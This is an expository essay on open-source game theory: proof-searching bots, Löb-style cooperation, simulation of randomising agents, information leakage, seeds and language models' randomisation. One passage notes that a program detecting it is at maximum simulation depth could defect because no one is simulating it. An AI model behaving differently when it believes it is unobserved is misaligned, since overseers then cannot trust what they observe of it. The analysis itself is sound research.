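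A program that must act in finite time has to limit its search for proofs. Critch and colleagues describe DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which defects unless it finds a proof of at most k characters that the opponent cooperates. They also describe CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects.

```
def dupoc_bot(o, s, r):
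    if provable_within(k, "o cooperates with dupoc_bot"):
        return "cooperate"
    else:
        return "defect"

def cupod_bot(o, s, r):
    if provable_within(k, "o defects against cupod_bot"):
        return "defect"
    else:
        return "cooperate"
```

The limit on proof length matters even against the simplest opponents. If k is 10, CupodBot cooperates with DefectBot, because no proof that DefectBot defects fits in ten characters. If k is a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, CupodBot finds a proof and defects.

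Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, gives a version of Löb's theorem that accounts for the length of proofs, which the version above does not. Let p(k) be a statement about programs with limit k, such as "two DupocBots with limit k cooperate". Suppose the proof system can show, for all large k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then p(k) is true. Then p(k) is true for every k above some threshold. Roughly speaking, one proof of fixed length covers all these values of k at once. Applying it to a particular k mostly means writing out the digits of k. A large k has far fewer than k digits, so the whole proof fits within the limit when k is large enough.

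Two DupocBots therefore cooperate when k is large. They are also a program equilibrium, because DupocBot, like CliqueBot, never cooperates with a program that defects. Critch reports seeing dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists try to predict this outcome, and all of them, Critch included, were wrong at first. When Critch and colleagues later gave about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty five minutes to discuss the problem in small groups, around 95% predicted defection.

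By the same argument, two CupodBots *defect* when k is large. A proof that they defect would make them defect, so such a proof exists. This is odd because CupodBot seems the nicer of the two programs. It cooperates by default and never defects against an opponent that cooperates. But each program's default applies only when its proof search fails, and here both searches succeed.

Critch and colleagues warn that two organisations may be getting along mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict trouble. If each is ready to defect once it is confident that the other will, revealing their inner workings to each other could make that expectation self-fulfilling. They suggest that organisations which expect to become transparent in this way should first adopt DupocBot's policy.

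A probabilistic DupocBot cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. For large k and any q of at least one half, when two of these programs play each other, both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or at least q² if their coin flips are independent. With q = 0.9, these lower bounds are 0.8 and 0.81. Each program proves a bound on the other's probability of cooperating without needing to predict the other's coin flip.

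None of these theorems establishes how large k must be. Levine lists this as an open problem and suggests starting with two explicit programs in a weak proof system and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate. The alphabetical search is impractically slow, because the number of texts to check grows exponentially with their length. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If both programs tried the proof of mutual cooperation first, they would finish in a fraction of a second. But that would require some of the prior arrangement that CliqueBot needs, since the right proof depends on how both programs are written.

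### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates when the two meet, but they couldn't prove it. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues later proved it for every k, using a concrete proof system (*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, November 2026).

Their argument swaps the words "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere.

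1. Swapping the two actions throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length.
2. Swapping them throughout DupocBot's code, including in the statement it tries to prove, gives CupodBot's code, and vice versa.
3. So if we swap them in both programs, each search succeeds or fails as before, and both programs' actions are swapped.
4. But swapping the actions in DupocBot and CupodBot only makes them trade places, so the match is the same as before. If both had cooperated, the swapped match would have both defecting, which is a contradiction. The same goes for both defecting. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions.
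5. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects. So DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

The first step is the difficult one. Critch and colleagues had considered an argument from symmetry and rejected it, because swapping the actions in the programs doesn't swap them inside the proof checker. If the checker represents cooperation as 0 and defection as 1, a proof about one may not become a proof about the other, since 0 and 1 have different properties. Duclaux and colleagues give their system two new symbols for the actions, and an axiom that one of them equals 0 and the other equals 1, without specifying which. They also had to find a new way to name programs within a proof, because swapping the symbols has to turn DupocBot's name into CupodBot's, and an ordinary code number would stay the same.

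The full set of results, with the payoffs used here and a large k, is as follows.

| | Player 2: DupocBot | Player 2: CupodBot |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: DupocBot** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 |
| **Player 1: CupodBot** | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |

A player who had to choose between these two programs would do better with DupocBot whatever the other player chose.

Duclaux and colleagues wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The formalisation runs to about 159,000 lines and took about two months. The researchers designed the definitions and the statements to prove, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. A reader who trusts Lean and the underlying logic library has to check only ten definitions to know what the theorems mean. Twelve programs make 78 possible matches, including each program against itself, and the formalisation settles 69.

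### When a search fails

In the match between DupocBot and CupodBot, both searches fail. DupocBot defects because it finds no proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot cooperates because it finds no proof that DupocBot defects. Each program has the other's exact source code and is trying to prove a true statement about what the other will do, but every proof of that statement is longer than k characters.

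Three claims are easy to confuse here:

- There is no proof of at most k characters that the opponent cooperates.
- There is a proof that the opponent defects.
- There is a proof that no proof of at most k characters shows that the opponent cooperates.

A failed search shows only that the program found no proof within its search limit. DupocBot defects when it finds no proof that the opponent will cooperate, but it does so because its designer chose that rule, not because the failure shows that the opponent will defect. CupodBot's designer chose the opposite rule, so it cooperates when it finds no proof that the opponent will defect.

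The third claim can require a very long proof. For any particular k, a program could in principle check every text of up to k characters and record that none was a proof, but that record would be far longer than k. Duclaux and colleagues show that there isn't always a proof of at most k characters showing what a program does after its search fails. Their AntiBot searches for a proof of at most k characters that it defects against a copy of itself, then cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof would have shown something false. So it defects, and the statement that it defects is true but has no proof that short.

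This leaves the nine other matches open. One of them pits DupocBot against a program that cooperates with everyone except CupodBot. That program looks for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, fails to find one, and cooperates. To cooperate in return, DupocBot would have to prove, in at most k characters, that a search of the same size fails. Whether it can depends on how many characters it takes to prove that a system has no contradiction shorter than a given length, which is an unsolved problem in logic. Duclaux and colleagues assume in their main results that the proof needs more than k characters, in which case DupocBot defects against a program that cooperates with it.

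Limiting proof searches affects PrudentBot even more. With unlimited searches, it can use PA+1 to confirm that PA's searches fail, but a limited PrudentBot can't do this. Duclaux and colleagues show that a limited PrudentBot exists and exploits CooperateBot as intended. But if there are no short proofs of failure, it defects against DupocBot and copies of itself.

An agent could also have some degree of confidence in a statement it hasn't proved yet. Levine points to logical induction, a method that prices each mathematical statement like a share that pays out if the statement is proved. The prices must not allow any reasonably fast trading strategy with limited losses to make unlimited profits. An agent using this method could assign a probability to "the opponent cooperates" and revise it while still searching for a proof.

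### "If I cooperate, it cooperates"

DupocBot looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates. Critch and colleagues also describe CIMCIC, which cooperates if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates". This conditional statement is weaker because it follows from "the opponent cooperates" but does not establish whether the opponent will cooperate.

For large k, CIMCIC cooperates with its own copy and with DupocBot. Löb's theorem again prevents a stand-off between two CIMCICs, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that its cooperation implies the other's. A proof that both cooperate would also prove this conditional, and so would make them cooperate.

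In formal logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, so an agent that defects makes both "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates" and "if I cooperate, the opponent defects" true. This doesn't harm CIMCIC, because there is no short proof that it will defect. Such a proof would also establish that if CIMCIC cooperates, the opponent cooperates, and CIMCIC would then cooperate, contradicting the proof.

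A related program, DIMCID, defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the opponent defects". Duclaux and colleagues show that DIMCID defects against every opponent when k, the limit on proof length, is large. This contradicts the plausible claim by Critch and colleagues that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot, which never defects. A short proof that DIMCID defects could be extended by a few characters to prove the conditional, because a conditional with a false premise is true. DIMCID would find that proof and defect. Since a proof that DIMCID defects would make it defect, Löb's theorem implies that it does. Against CooperateBot, DIMCID therefore proves "if I cooperate, CooperateBot defects", which is true only because DIMCID doesn't cooperate.

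In the 2012 discussion about telepathy, the participant who had suggested the word "telepathy" thought that these agents see each other's strategies, while ordinary players have to guess at actions. Another replied that knowing "if I do A, my opponent does B" is weaker than knowing that the opponent does B. The first participant took this to mean that the conditional describes the opponent's strategy, which is to see what the other player does and respond.

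The second participant disagreed, saying that the opponent works out its action from the other player's *code*. It doesn't follow the rule "see what the other player does, and if it is A, do B", because it can't see what the other player does. The first then suggested that the opponent could follow the rule "play whatever I think the other will play". The second replied that this wouldn't work either, because the opponent doesn't know what the other will play. Instead, it assumes for the sake of argument that it will take a certain action, and works out what the other would then do. One agent proves this conditional about the pair of them, and neither program needs to contain it as an instruction.

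Such an agent acts on what it can prove about its opponent's code, so it is misleading to say that "it responds to my action". Two programs that each waited for the other's action would wait forever, but with two FairBots neither has to go first. DupocBot's action can also differ from its opponent's, even when it has all the source code. It defects against CupodBot, which cooperates, because it cannot prove that CupodBot will cooperate. Or suppose that two DupocBots have each found their proof, and then a hardware fault makes player 1's program output "defect". Player 2's program still cooperates, because the code it read has not changed.

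## The difference between code, mixed strategy and coin flips

When two probabilistic DupocBots meet, each proves a bound on how often the other cooperates, but neither learns how the other's coin will land. Running the opponent's program has a similar limit, because a run with new random numbers can have a different outcome from the actual game. Someone who studies a randomising program may therefore learn its probabilities, or its next action if she can also access its random bits. Whether the players cooperate can depend on which of these she learns.

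### Two kinds of simulation

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies this in a setting with one-way access. Bob sends a robot to play for him, and Alice can pay a fixed cost to analyse the robot before she acts. She learns the robot's probability of taking each action if the simulation is mixed-strategy, and the action it will take if the simulation is pure-strategy. She then plays a best response to what she has learned, choosing the one Bob likes best if there are several.

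"Simulation" is a loose term here, since the results also apply to other ways of predicting the robot, such as reading its code and reasoning about it. The two names describe what Alice learns from the analysis, and she can apply either kind of simulation to the same robot.

In the formula action = p(o, s, r), a mixed-strategy simulation tells her how likely each action is as r varies, while a pure-strategy simulation tells her the action for the r that the robot will really use. If b is the robot's action, her expected payoff before she pays the cost is

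- mixed-strategy simulation: max over a of (average over b of u₁(a, b))
- pure-strategy simulation: average over b of (max over a of u₁(a, b))

A pure-strategy simulation lets her choose a different reply for each way the robot's coin might land, whereas a mixed-strategy simulation makes her choose one reply for all of them. Her payoff with the pure-strategy simulation is therefore never lower, before any deduction for simulating.

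Kovařík and colleagues illustrate the difference with rock-paper-scissors. Bob can send Uniform-bot, which uses a random number generator to play each action a third of the time. Or he can pick at random among Rock-bot, Paper-bot and Scissors-bot, each of which always plays the action in its name. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, Alice's average payoffs before costs are:

| What Bob sends | No simulation | Mixed-strategy simulation | Pure-strategy simulation |
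|---|---|---|---|
| **Uniform-bot** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **One of the three fixed robots, at random** | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The fixed robots are like the coin a player tosses at home before submitting a program, because studying a robot reveals the result of Bob's random choice.

Bob can also mix the two kinds of robot. Suppose he sends Uniform-bot 30% of the time and Rock-bot the other 70%, so that Alice faces rock 80% of the time. Without simulating, she plays paper and averages 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. A mixed-strategy simulation tells her which robot she faces, but paper is a best response to both, so she still averages 0.7 and the simulation fee is wasted. A pure-strategy simulation would raise her average to 1. The benefit of pure-strategy simulation depends only on the overall odds of each move, while the benefit of mixed-strategy simulation also depends on how much of the randomness comes from Bob's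 choice of robot and how much from the robot itself.

Running a robot once with new random numbers reveals less than either kind of simulation, and programs like GroundedFairBot get only this information. Cooper and colleagues contrast their own programs, which see one sampled action per run, with an earlier design whose programs could read each other's mixed strategies and so needed to simulate each opponent only once. A robot that cooperates with probability 5/6 has about a 16% chance of cooperating in ten trial runs in a row, so even ten samples can make it look as if it always cooperates.

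### Trust when Alice can read the action

In rock-paper-scissors, either kind of simulation would help Alice or make no difference. Their effect is less obvious in games where both players could gain from cooperating. In the trust game that Kovařík and colleagues use, Bob's robot asks Alice for a loan of $100,000. If she trusts it, the robot can cooperate and split a profit of $40,000 with her, or defect and keep her money. The payoffs below are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

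| Trust game | Robot: cooperate | Robot: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: trust** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| **Alice: walk out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Alice walks out in every equilibrium. If she were going to trust the robot, Bob would make it defect.

Now suppose Alice can run a pure-strategy simulation that lowers her payoff by 2. If she always simulates and Bob always sends a cooperative robot, their payoffs are 18 and 20, but this outcome isn't stable. Alice can gain 2 by trusting the robot without simulating it, and if she always does that, Bob can make it defect.

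Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, show how to find the equilibrium of such a game. Each player randomises so as to leave the other indifferent. Suppose Bob sends a defecting robot with probability d. Alice then averages

- from trusting blindly: 20(1 − d) − 100d = 20 − 120d
- from simulating, then trusting only a cooperator: 20(1 − d) − 2 = 18 − 20d

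These are equal when d is 0.02, meaning the robot defects one time in fifty. A cooperative robot earns Bob 20 whether or not Alice simulates, while a defecting robot earns him 100 if she trusts it blindly and 0 if she simulates. He is indifferent between the two when she trusts blindly 20% of the time and simulates the other 80%. Alice then averages 17.6 and Bob 20, instead of 0 each.

If the payoff Alice gives up to simulate Bob falls from 2 to 1, she still simulates 80% of the time, because that rate keeps Bob indifferent. His defection rate falls from 2% to 1%.

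Simulation makes trust possible but does not guarantee it, because Alice walking out is still an equilibrium. If she is sure that the robot will defect, she has no reason to pay to confirm it.

The 2023 paper has a more general theorem about generalised trust games, where both players would do better than in any equilibrium if Bob could publicly commit to a single action. Except in some games where Alice's best responses tie, pure-strategy simulation always adds an equilibrium that is better for both players than every original one, provided that simulating takes little from Alice's payoff.

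### Trust when Alice can read only the probabilities

With mixed-strategy simulation, the good equilibrium disappears. Suppose Bob replaces a robot that always cooperates with one that cooperates 99% of the time. Alice will see the difference when she simulates it, but she won't give up an average profit of 18.8 to avoid a 1% risk. So Bob gains by lowering the robot's cooperation rate, and he can keep lowering it.

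| Robot's cooperation rate | Alice's average from trusting | After paying 2 to simulate | Bob's average if she trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| 99% | 18.8 | 16.8 | 20.8 |
| 85% | 2 | 0 | 32 |
| 83.3% | 0 | −2 | 33.3 |

If the robot cooperates with probability q, trusting it earns Alice 20q − 100(1 − q), or 120q − 100. This covers the simulation cost of 2 if q is at least 102/120, or 85%. But Alice has already spent the 2 when she decides whether to trust the robot, so she trusts it whenever trusting earns her at least 0. Bob can therefore lower q to 100/120, or 83.3%.

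A robot that cooperates more than 83.3% of the time is worse for Bob than the 83.3% robot, whether Alice simulates or trusts blindly, so he won't send one. Trusting a robot at or below 83.3% earns Alice nothing on average, so she always loses 2 by simulating. She therefore doesn't simulate, so Bob may as well send a robot that always defects, and Alice walks out.

The argument doesn't depend on Alice breaking ties in Bob's favor. If she broke them against him, he could send a robot that cooperates very slightly more than 83.3% of the time.

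A participant in the 2012 discussion about telepathy raised the same problem for the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose an agent would cooperate with any opponent that cooperates 99% of the time, as long as the opponent does so only in return for cooperation. With the payoffs used earlier, the opponent then averages 3.02 and the agent 2.97. The agent still does far better than the 1 it would get from mutual defection, but the opponent gains by offering 99% instead of 100%. The participant answered that the agent should defect against the 99% cooperator, so that opponents do better by offering full cooperation.

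Alice could use this answer too, by walking out on any robot that cooperates less than 100% of the time. Kovařík and colleagues rule this out by assuming that she plays a best response after simulating. That assumption is reasonable for a person who has just found an average profit of 18.8, but less so for a program she sends in her place, which can carry out whatever threat she wrote into it. So the collapse of trust depends on both the robot's hidden coin and Alice's inability to commit herself. But a program that refuses every 99% cooperator also turns down good deals with opponents who can't or won't change.

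This kind of manoeuvre can work even better against a cruder prediction. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if it predicted that the participant would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that she would also take an open box containing $1,000. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) considers a predictor that simulates the participant several times, with different random choices, and predicts whichever choice is more common. Randomising can help her here. With 101 simulations, if she takes only the closed box three times in four, that choice is almost certain to be the majority, so she gets the million plus an average of $250 from the open box. With only one simulation, she would lose the million a quarter of the time. The paper presents this as evidence against treating the real and simulated participants as one person who necessarily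 makes the same choice.

One version of Newcomb's problem from the 2012 discussion removes the incentive to randomize. The predictor works out the probability that the participant will take only the closed box, and puts that fraction of $1 million in it. Each percentage point of probability that she will take both boxes then costs her $10,000 and gains her $10 on average.

### When the probabilities are enough

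Reading the probabilities can still support cooperation if Alice has a better fallback than walking out. Kovařík and colleagues add an option for her to trust the robot partially, for example by secretly registering her business somewhere with higher taxes but more secure banks.

| Partial-trust game | Robot: cooperate | Robot: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: full trust** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
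| **Alice: partial trust** | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| **Alice: walk out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the robot cooperates with probability q, full trust earns her 120q − 100 on average, and partial trust earns her 10q − 25(1 − q), or 35q − 25. She is indifferent between them when

120q − 100 = 35q − 25, so 85q = 75 and q = 75/85, or about 88.2%.

Bob now has a reason to stop at 88.2%. At that rate, Alice trusts the robot fully and Bob averages 29.4. If he goes any lower, she switches to partial trust, and he gets at most 14.3.

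Alice averages 5.9 by trusting the 88.2% robot, which is more than the simulation cost of 2. Bob still bluffs sometimes in equilibrium, sending the 88.2% robot 92% of the time and a robot that always defects the other 8%. Alice simulates about 31% of the time and otherwise trusts partially without simulating. She averages 3.4 and Bob averages 17.2. Both would do better with pure-strategy simulation, since the equilibrium with payoffs of 17.6 and 20 also exists in this game.

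Partial trust helps because it offers Alice a better ratio of gain to risk. She could gain 10 or lose 25, compared with 20 or 100 under full trust. Tossing a coin between full trust and walking out would halve both her expected gain and her expected loss compared with full trust, leaving the ratio unchanged. Kovařík and colleagues prove that mixed-strategy simulation helps both players in a class of games with graded trust if some lower level of trust has a better ratio than full trust and Bob gains enough from being trusted fully.

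The robot must also not know how far Alice trusts it. If it did, Bob would make it always defect against partial trust and cooperate 83.3% of the time in return for full trust, and Alice would be no better off than before. Another theorem in the same paper generalizes this result. If the robot sees Alice's action before choosing its own, mixed-strategy simulation adds no equilibrium that is better for both players, because Bob can make one of her actions barely acceptable and all the others worse. This applies to the original trust game, where the robot acts only after it has her money.

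Another class of games combines trust with coordination. In one example, Alice and Bob, a robot, each pick one of two projects, and both get 0 if their choices differ. If they pick the same project, each gets 20 when Alice trusts Bob and Bob cooperates. If she trusts Bob and Bob defects, Bob gets 40 and she loses 99. If she walks out of the project, she gets 9 or 10, depending on the project, and Bob loses 99. Either player can stay out of the game for a payoff of 1.

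Without simulation, both stay out. Bob would be tempted to defect, so Alice would walk out and Bob would lose 99. With mixed-strategy simulation, Bob can send a robot that cooperates just often enough for Alice to prefer trusting it to walking out. Alice then gets only what she could get anyway, as in the original trust game, but here that is 9 or 10 instead of 0. She still has a reason to simulate, because Bob sometimes sends a robot that picks his favourite project instead of hers.

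Probably no simple rule covers all games. Kovařík and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to determine whether mixed-strategy simulation adds an equilibrium that is better for both players, so no known method is fast for every large game.

### When Alice can learn too much

So far the stronger kind of simulation has always been at least as good for cooperation. But it can also hurt one or both players. In zero-sum games, as the 2023 paper shows, only the player who simulates can benefit. In other games, the ability to simulate can harm the player who has it:

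| Commitment game | Bob: left | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Alice: down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Bob does better with left whatever Alice does, so she plays down. She gets 2 and he gets 1. If she can simulate him without reducing her payoff and he expects her to, he plays right. Her best response is up, so she gets 1 and he gets 2. Being able to predict Bob leaves her worse off, as omniscience does for a driver in Chicken.

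Simulation can hurt both players if cooperation depends on a secret. In another example from the 2023 paper, Alice invites Bob to join a startup that will earn them 100 each. Bob will keep his share in an account with a four-letter password, which Alice can try to guess. If she succeeds, she gets 200 and he gets −10. If she fails, she goes to jail and gets −999. There are 26⁴ = 456,976 possible passwords, so without simulation she doesn't try, and Bob joins. With a cheap pure-strategy simulation, she would learn the password and steal his money. Bob expects this and refuses to join, so neither earns the 100.

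A mixed-strategy simulation doesn't cause this problem, because Alice would learn only that Bob chooses each password with equal probability, which she could have guessed. Kovařík and colleagues use the same idea to prove that mixed-strategy simulation sometimes helps where pure-strategy simulation doesn't. They modify the partial-trust game by letting Bob opt out at the start and adding a password for Alice to guess. Bob opts out if Alice can predict his exact choices, which is worse for both than if she had walked out. The equilibrium with the 88.2% robot still exists when she can predict only his probabilities.

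So neither kind of simulation is better in general. In the trust game, Alice needs to know how the robot's coin will land, because Bob exploits her uncertainty about it. In the password game, Bob needs to be able to hide his coin.

### When a little leaks out

There are many cases between knowing only the probabilities and knowing the exact action. In *Adversarial Leakage in Games*, Alon, Emek and colleagues (2010) study zero-sum games in which a player either wins (1) or loses (0). The opponent knows the player's mixed strategy and also gets the answers to b yes-or-no questions about the action she has picked.

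In a simple case, one player hides in one of eight boxes and a seeker may open one of them. The hider's best mixed strategy is to choose each box with equal probability. If the seeker could also ask well-chosen yes-or-no questions about the hider's location, each answer would rule out half of the remaining boxes.

| Leaked answers | Seeker finds her | Hider wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 7/8 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
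| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |

Each answer doubles her risk of losing. Alon and colleagues prove that an answer can never more than double it if she plays the strategy that is best without leaks. If she loses with probability ε when nothing leaks, she still wins with probability at least 1 − 2ᵇ·ε after b answers. With ε = 0.001, for example, she wins at least 96.8% of the time after five answers.

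Her chance of winning also has an upper bound. If she can guarantee a win with probability at most q when nothing leaks, then after b answers she can guarantee at most q raised to the power 2ᵇ, so each further answer squares the bound. If q is 0.999, thirteen answers bring the bound below 0.03%.

An opponent can need far fewer answers to beat a player every time than to identify her action. In a game where she has 65,536 actions and q is one half, identifying her action takes 16 answers, but five are enough to beat her every time. Because q is one half, her opponent has a reply that beats at least half of her actions. Another reply beats at least half of the actions that survive the first, and so on. Continuing this way produces a list of at most 17 replies that includes one to beat each of her actions. Her opponent only needs to know which reply on the list to use, and five answers can distinguish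 up to 32.

A leak can also change which mixed strategy is best. In one game that Alon and colleagues construct, a player with nine actions wins half the time by tossing a coin to choose between two of them. But a single answer reveals the result of the toss, and then she always loses. If she instead chooses evenly among the other seven actions, she wins only 3/7 of the time without a leak, but at least 1/7 of the time with one.

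*Security Games with Information Leakage* (2015) makes a related point about guards. Suppose two guards protect two of four equally valuable targets, and an attacker can see whether target 1 has a guard. The defender could toss a coin between guarding targets 1 and 2 and guarding 3 and 4, or she could choose evenly among all six pairs. Each target has a guard half the time under both plans, so they are equally good without the leak. With the leak, the attacker always beats the coin toss by attacking target 3 if target 1 has a guard and target 1 if it doesn't. If the defender chooses among all six pairs, she still stops one attack in six. Someone who read the program that assigns the guards could see this difference, but someone who knew only each target's chance of having a guard could not.

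Von Neumann's theorem implies that in a zero-sum game without leaks, an opponent gains nothing by learning the player's optimal mixed strategy. Alon and colleagues find that this changes when some of the player's randomness leaks. They compare an opponent who sees the player's probabilities before choosing his questions with one who has to announce his questions first. In some games, the first opponent gains from every answer, while the second gains almost nothing until the number of answers reaches a threshold, and then wins every time. Reading a program's code can therefore become more useful once a little of its randomness leaks, because the code helps the reader decide what to ask. The difference between the two opponents disappears if the second can instead choose his questions at random and keep them secret.

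A player with plenty of random bits can reduce the harm from leaks. Suppose each of her coin tosses has a one-in-ten chance of leaking, independently of the others. If she tosses twice and shows heads only when the results match, an opponent learns nothing about what she will show unless he sees both tosses, which happens one time in a hundred. *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy* (2017) gives a more efficient method for repeated games such as matching pennies. If a certain fraction of her random bits leaks, the player can secure the same payoff as if she knew which ones had leaked and could discard them.

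### Seeds and adversaries

Computers often produce "random" numbers by calculation. A pseudorandom generator is a fixed procedure that turns a short starting number, called a seed, into a long sequence that looks random. Anyone who knows the procedure and the seed can reproduce the whole sequence. Here is a program for matching pennies with the seed in its text:

```
def seeded_coin(o, s, r):
    bits = pseudorandom_bits(seed=48213)
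    if bits[0] == 0:
        return "heads"
    else:
        return "tails"
```

To an opponent who hasn't read its code, seeded_coin looks like fair_coin. An opponent who has read it can run the generator and win every time. In Bob's terms, seeded_coin is a Rock-bot, though it takes slightly longer to recognise. If the program drew its seed from r when it ran, the same reader would know the procedure but not the result. If it read the seed from a file, the seed would be part of its private state, and the reader could predict the result only with access to that file.

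Sometimes players want the seed to be readable. Cooper and colleagues suggest that programs could get shared random numbers by combining random seeds that their players wrote into them, much as two programs combined coin tosses in the game of fight or relinquish. But a seed of limited length sets a maximum depth for the simulations. A program that detected it was at that depth could safely defect, because no other program would be simulating it. Cooper and colleagues hope that long enough seeds would make this impractical to exploit.

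Computer scientists make a similar distinction when they analyse online algorithms, which must handle each request before seeing the next. They measure such an algorithm against an adversary who knows its code and chooses the requests. An oblivious adversary chooses all the requests in advance, while an adaptive adversary sees how the algorithm responds to each one before choosing the next. Against a program that plays 100 rounds of matching pennies, these adversaries would win the following number of rounds on average.

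| The adversary knows the code and | New toss each round | One toss, reused every round | Seed in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **fixes all moves in advance (oblivious)** | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| **sees each round's result (adaptive)** | 50 | 99.5 | 100 |
| **also knows every toss in advance** | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The middle column shows why it matters how often a program randomises. A program that tosses a coin once and repeats the result has the same chance of showing heads in round 50 as one that tosses every round, but an adaptive adversary can learn the result from the first round and predict the rest.

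Language models have trouble producing this kind of randomness themselves, although they generate text by sampling. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, asked six models to choose one letter with a stated probability and another otherwise. When the two probabilities were unequal and the models reasoned before answering, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash picked the more likely letter every time, and the others almost always did. The models did far better with a tool that returned random numbers. Haiku's average error fell from 16.8 percentage points to 2.1, about what chance alone would produce in a sample of that size.

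Foster also showed the models their own previous choices, without giving them the tool. When the stated probability was one half, five of the six then chose each letter about half the time, but they switched letters between 80% and 99% of the time. An opponent who knew only the overall frequencies would have guessed the next letter correctly about half the time, while one who had seen the last choice would have been right at least 80% of the time by guessing the other letter.

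Having the tool didn't make the models unpredictable in an actual game, a version of matching pennies with unequal prizes, because some of them often chose not to use it. Foster estimates that an opponent could have earned 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the six models. An agent may not randomize even if its prompt describes a fair coin or it can calculate the right probabilities.

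### Private state

Private state can hide a program's next move from someone reading its code, just as coin flips do. If a program for matching pennies shows heads whenever the last digit of a thermometer reading is even, a reader who can't see the thermometer has a 50% chance of guessing the move.

The reader can, however, work out what the program would do for any reading she imagines. *Towards a New Decision Theory* gives an example that depends on this. A predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks an AI for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the AI $10,000, but only if the AI would have handed over the $100 after heads. After tails, the predictor checks this by running the AI's code, S, on the input "heads". An AI whose code pays after heads gains $4,950 on average. The predictor can calculate S's response to every possible input without seeing X, the AI's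 actual memories and observations. But someone who has S and not X doesn't know which input the AI actually received.

Harsanyi's explanation of mixed strategies relies on private state of this kind, and nobody in it randomises. Suppose each player in matching pennies also gets a bonus for showing heads, equally likely to be any amount between −10 and +10 cents. Each player knows only her own bonus.

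If player 1 expects player 2 to show heads half the time, heads and tails earn her the same on average, apart from the bonus. So she shows heads if her bonus is positive and tails if it is negative. Player 2 reasons the same way. Each bonus is positive half the time, so both players' expectations are correct and they are in equilibrium. Neither player tosses a coin, and each strictly prefers the side she shows unless her bonus is exactly zero.

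Each player would still show heads exactly half the time if the bonus had a range of one cent, or a hundredth of a cent. Harsanyi proved in 1973 that almost every mixed equilibrium can arise as the limit of equilibria in which players respond to ever smaller private differences in payoffs. Economists call this purification, because pure strategies that depend on private information take the place of mixed ones.

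Foster's experiment contains an accidental example. In the version of the game with symmetrical prizes, when the model Gemma 4 played the row role and reasoned before choosing, it always chose whichever action the prompt listed first, in all 1,440 replies. Foster had listed each action first in half of the prompts, so the model chose each action exactly half the time. Someone who saw only the pooled choices might have concluded that the model was mixing perfectly, even though every choice was predictable from the prompt.

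Unseen observations and unseen coin flips leave a reader equally uncertain at first, but the uncertainty lasts for different lengths of time. The first round reveals a player's bonus that stays the same all evening, just as it reveals a coin toss that a program reuses. A spy may also be able to copy private state because it exists before the program acts, but can't copy beforehand a random bit that the program draws at the last moment.

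Private state can also be correlated with things the code's reader can observe herself. Suppose Bob's robot defects whenever the temperature is above a certain threshold, which happens one day in six. If Alice has read the code but doesn't know the temperature, she faces a robot that cooperates with probability 83.3%, and trusting it earns her nothing on average. If she buys a thermometer, she can trust the robot on cool days and walk out on hot ones, earning 16.7 on average. She can then predict what the robot will do without any further access to it, which would be impossible if it tossed a coin.

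## Partial knowledge of another agent's program

Even without the thermometer, Alice had every line of the robot's code. Most agents know less about each other. A firm may have watched a rival for years without seeing its internal rules, and a customer may query software whose code is secret. Programs with full access to each other's code can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, where ordinary players can't. Removing parts of that access shows which parts cooperation depends on.

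### Recognising a cooperator most of the time

The philosopher David Gauthier studied an early version of this problem in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). A constrained maximiser, in his terms, is disposed to cooperate with people she expects to cooperate in return and to defect against everyone else. A straightforward maximiser always defects in the prisoner's dilemma. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* sets out Gauthier's argument in two steps. First, it is rational for an agent to acquire the constrained disposition, because it gives her the most she can get from dealing with others who have it. Second, once she has the disposition, it is rational to act on it.

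Gauthier assumes that people are translucent, meaning that others recognise their dispositions more often than chance but sometimes get them wrong. If people were transparent, others could always see their dispositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that firms and countries may be more transparent than individuals, since they may have to deliberate in public before they act.

Suppose people meet at random, and a share r of them are constrained maximisers. Two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate with probability p, and otherwise both defect. A constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for her own kind with probability q, and gets exploited. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, they average

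- constrained maximiser: 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q
- straightforward maximiser: 1 + 4rq

Gauthier's condition for the constrained disposition to pay then becomes

p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/(2r).

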